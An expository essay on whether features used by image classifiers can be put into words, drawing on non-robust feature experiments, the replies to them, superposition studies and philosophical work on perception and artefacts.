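People can sometimes learn a machine's concept before they have a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study in which Schut and colleagues found unfamiliar concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. But if such teaching depends on worked examples, a word for the concept is useful only to people who have had the training. Similarly, professional chick sexers could recognise types of bird that they couldn't describe to a beginner.

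A feature that only software can detect, such as JPEG compression, can still be part of an explicit rule. But if the classifier is the only way to detect the feature, a rule such as "answer A if the input is w" may only restate the classifier's answer.

Even so, people can use a word before they fully understand it. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a model that rates answers as a person would, except that it scores longer ones higher. The person could ask for answers that are "good" by the model's standard but short, and then judge whether the results are what they wanted.

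## Are there features that no short description captures?

A classifier's decisions may be impossible to reduce to a short rule even if every feature it uses is easy to describe. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common classes by majority vote over 1,001 independent cues, each right 52% of the time. On average 520.5 cues are right, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8. The vote fails only when 500 or fewer are right, about 1.27 standard deviations below the average, so it succeeds about 90% of the time. A rule that names eleven of the cues is right about 55% of the time and agrees with the classifier on only about 56% of inputs. It recovers about 14% of the classifier's accuracy above chance, and a rule would need about 170 cues to recover half.

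A cue might be as simple as "the top left corner is brighter than the top right". But stating the whole rule means listing all 1,001 cues, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly three hours to apply the rule to one picture. People would also be unlikely to discover such cues by looking. To have an 80% chance of telling a cue that is right 52% of the time from a useless one, at the usual 5% significance threshold, they would need about 4,900 labelled examples.

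Real cues are rarely independent. If the correlation between any two of n cues being right is r, the variance of the number of correct cues is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the cues were independent. For 1,001 cues, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large. The table's correlated rows assume that the number of correct cues follows a bell curve.

| Correlation between any two cues | Vote over 1,001 cues | Vote over eleven cues | Share recovered |
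| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 55% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 54% | 75% |

Correlated cues partly repeat one another, so a vote among many cues loses most of its advantage over a vote among a few. The correlation may also have a cause that can be named. If hundreds of brightness cues rise together because one hospital uses a longer exposure, "longer exposure" can replace them all. But correlation can also make a rule harder to find. Suppose measurement M equals the class (+1 or −1) plus a large random amount, and measurement N equals that random amount alone. N is useless by itself, but M − N gives the class exactly.

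Some ways of sorting pictures have no short description. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of 50 words, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, ways to sort 10,000 pictures into two classes. Even if a description only has to match a sorting on 90% of the pictures, nearly all sortings have no 50-word description. But nearly all sortings are also arbitrary, like labels assigned by tossing a coin, and don't help classify new pictures. The count therefore doesn't show whether accurate classifiers use features that have no short description.

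### Predictive features that people don't see

*Adversarial examples* are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes can alter features that really do predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the networks.

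They define a feature f as any number calculated from the input x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the class y written as +1 or −1, f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after someone has made the worst possible small change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful for predicting the label, but small changes to the input can make its average correlation with the label negative. This definition is about how easily a feature can be reversed, not whether people can describe it. For example, "the sum of the pixel values is even" is easy to state, even though changing one pixel by one level can make it false.

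Ilyas and colleagues use a mathematical model with two bell-shaped classes to show how ordinary training favours such features. For example, suppose class A averages +1 on a visible measurement and +0.05 on a faint one, class B averages −1 and −0.05, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.02. The visible measurement alone is right 84% of the time and the faint one 99.4%. The best classifier uses both but gives the faint measurement 125 times as much weight per unit. Shifting the faint measurement by only 0.1 towards the other class lowers this classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to about 3%.

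To find out whether real pictures contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which only these features pointed to the right class:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. Alter the picture, within a small limit, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
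4. Label the altered picture with the target class, and train a new network on the whole set.

The new set looks mislabelled, because a picture labelled "cat" may still plainly show a dog. The researchers then tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
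| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the networks trained on altered pictures kept 62% and 40% of the original accuracy above chance. The 43.7% result is more striking because a network that learned only what people see in that set would label dogs as cats and get nearly every normal picture wrong.

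Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that networks can learn from changes that people overlook. It doesn't isolate any single feature or show that none can be described.

### Replies to the experiment

*Distill* published six comments on the paper with the researchers' answers. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether altering the pictures had added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. If a picture's label is random, a slight push towards "cat" can add a little of what people recognise as a cat, and nothing else in the set counteracts it. Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten robust features. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, so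 leakage could explain at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. With the fixed rule, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for the 43.7%.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these pictures and with standard adversarial examples. In the table, a network that learned the hidden features does well on the correct labels, and one that learned the visible features does well on the shifted labels. The shifted labels replace each class with the next one in CIFAR-10's list, so a dog is labeled "frog".

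| Alteration | Also fools a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones when 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple brightness rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every test picture. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network fragile, even though the task had no hidden features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial samples that involve non-robust features from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

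In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They also discuss a case in which the hidden information can be put into words. If a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a new network trained on that label can learn the same association and use it to recognise real frogs. A training set that looks mislabelled can therefore teach an ordinary feature such as "green background".

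Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They built one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained separate networks on each version to predict labels, match altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods.

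Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The ratio is not corrected for chance, so 0.307 may still mean that the networks learned something. If the original pictures gave 90% accuracy, it would correspond to about 28%. Whether other kinds of network would learn the same features also matters little for explaining a classifier trained on labels. The result is more relevant to whether those features belong to the things in the pictures.

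### Ordinary features that share directions

Adversarial examples may also exploit features that are ordinary one by one. A network can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap, as in the earlier example of two units that represented dogs, France and tax. Researchers call this *superposition*. When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

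where aⱼ is the feature's true strength, and the sum adds interference from every other active feature i, according to how far its direction vᵢ overlaps with vⱼ. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. Raising each of them by only 0.02 raises the reading for "cat" by 1.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this account on small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were easier to fool, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. In an ordinary image network, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse-autoencoder features in the last block from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but a weaker attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition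 directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability to attacks superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled how much features overlapped by adding a narrow layer just before an image classifier's final scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of the classes it didn't target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-unit networks were also less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit ones. In an artificial task with a unit for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable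 but may not be necessary.

If this account is right, a change that looks like noise may consist of many slight changes to features that have names. The change could seem indescribable because people examined pixels or single units instead of the directions the network uses. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the account also explains the results from the relabelled training sets, because the altered pictures would contain mixtures of useful features, but they didn't test this. Even if every feature had a name, a mixture of hundreds would be as hard to use as the vote over 1,001 cues.

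### Can people sense or read such features?

Some experiments suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to these changes. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a study by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered pictures, such as a cat made to look more like a dog, could fool people who had little time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes affect people.

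In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. The images ranged from patterns like television static to photographs and 3D objects, and for most of the images, people's guesses matched the machine's label more often than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the short list of labels on offer. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images, labels, attack and training data.

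Guessing the label of a visible pattern is also different from noticing a change of a few grey levels. Even if a faint change sways people's judgements, they may be unable to say what swayed them, like the chick sexers who could not explain their decisions. Sensitivity to a feature is therefore evidence that people can perceive it, but not that they can put it into words.

Training for robustness gives better evidence that classifiers can work with legible features. In *adversarial training*, a network learns from pictures altered to mislead it as much as possible within a set limit. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work in which units of such networks matched concepts people understand. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, adversarial training reduces the weight on faint measurements, so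 the gradient aligns more closely with the visible difference between the classes.

However, adversarial training produces a different classifier, usually less accurate on normal pictures. Reading its features doesn't explain the original network, and the lost accuracy may have come from the features that were hard to read.

### Real properties or artefacts?

Buckner asks whether features that only networks detect are real properties of things, and compares this to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald observed so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue after that time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they are used to reasoning with it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped human perception to pick out properties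 that help prediction. Buckner points out that this justifies some trust in the features people perceive but doesn't rule out others. A network might detect features that predict equally well but that human ancestors never needed.

Alternatively, the features could be artefacts. A camera's optics produce lens flare, the bright streak that a strong light leaves in a photograph, but the flare can help predict where the light is. Buckner argues that scientists usually treat such artefacts as obstacles, even when they are useful for prediction, and that machine learning needs a theory for recognising its own artefacts.

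The experiments suggest some tests for telling genuine features from artefacts, though none is decisive. Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as belonging to the data if it works on new pictures. But their new pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so a trace of how someone gathered or shrank the pictures would also pass. Li and colleagues require a feature to be useful across training methods. A planted marker or a colour cast might pass that test, while a faint but genuine sign of disease could fail it, because learning the sign would do little to help a network fill in hidden patches. A better test is to photograph the same kinds of things with different equipment and check whether the feature still predicts the class, though this can rule out only the sources of artefacts that somebody has thought to change.

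Buckner also doubts that people would feel they understood an explanation based on features they can never perceive, though an augmented-reality headset might make some of those features visible. One reply is that scientists already explain things with properties nobody can see, such as magnetic fields, but scientists can state what their instruments measure. A headset that only displayed a classifier's output would not tell its wearer what the classifier had detected.

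### Undescribed, long or imperceptible

People may call a feature indescribable because nobody has described it yet, because its description is too long to use, or because they can't perceive it. These cases need different remedies.

| Feature | Can people perceive it? | Description | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undescribed | Yes | Possibly short, but nobody has found it | The bead on a chick before Biederman and Shiffrar's sketch | Comparing examples and testing a proposed description on new people |
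| Long | Perhaps, one part at a time | Too many clauses to apply | The vote over 1,001 cues | Finding a common cause, or accepting a partial rule |
| Imperceptible | No | Possibly short, in terms of a measurement | Heavy JPEG compression | Software or another instrument |

A feature can belong in more than one row. For example, a rule that combines thousands of higher-order correlations between pixels may be both long and imperceptible. Introducing a new word for a machine's concept can shorten the wording of a rule, but checking whether an input fits the rule still takes the same amount of work.

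The features in the relabelled training sets are hard for people to perceive at the size used, and nobody has described them one by one. It is not known whether they also need a long description. Researchers could test this by training explicit rules on the fixed-rule set, using measured quantities such as the strength of fine detail in different directions, and then trying the rules on normal pictures. If a rule with a dozen measurements came close to the network's 43.7% accuracy, the features would have a short description despite being hard to perceive. If accuracy rose only gradually as the rule grew to thousands of measurements, that would suggest they need a long description, although a better choice of measurements might still shorten it.
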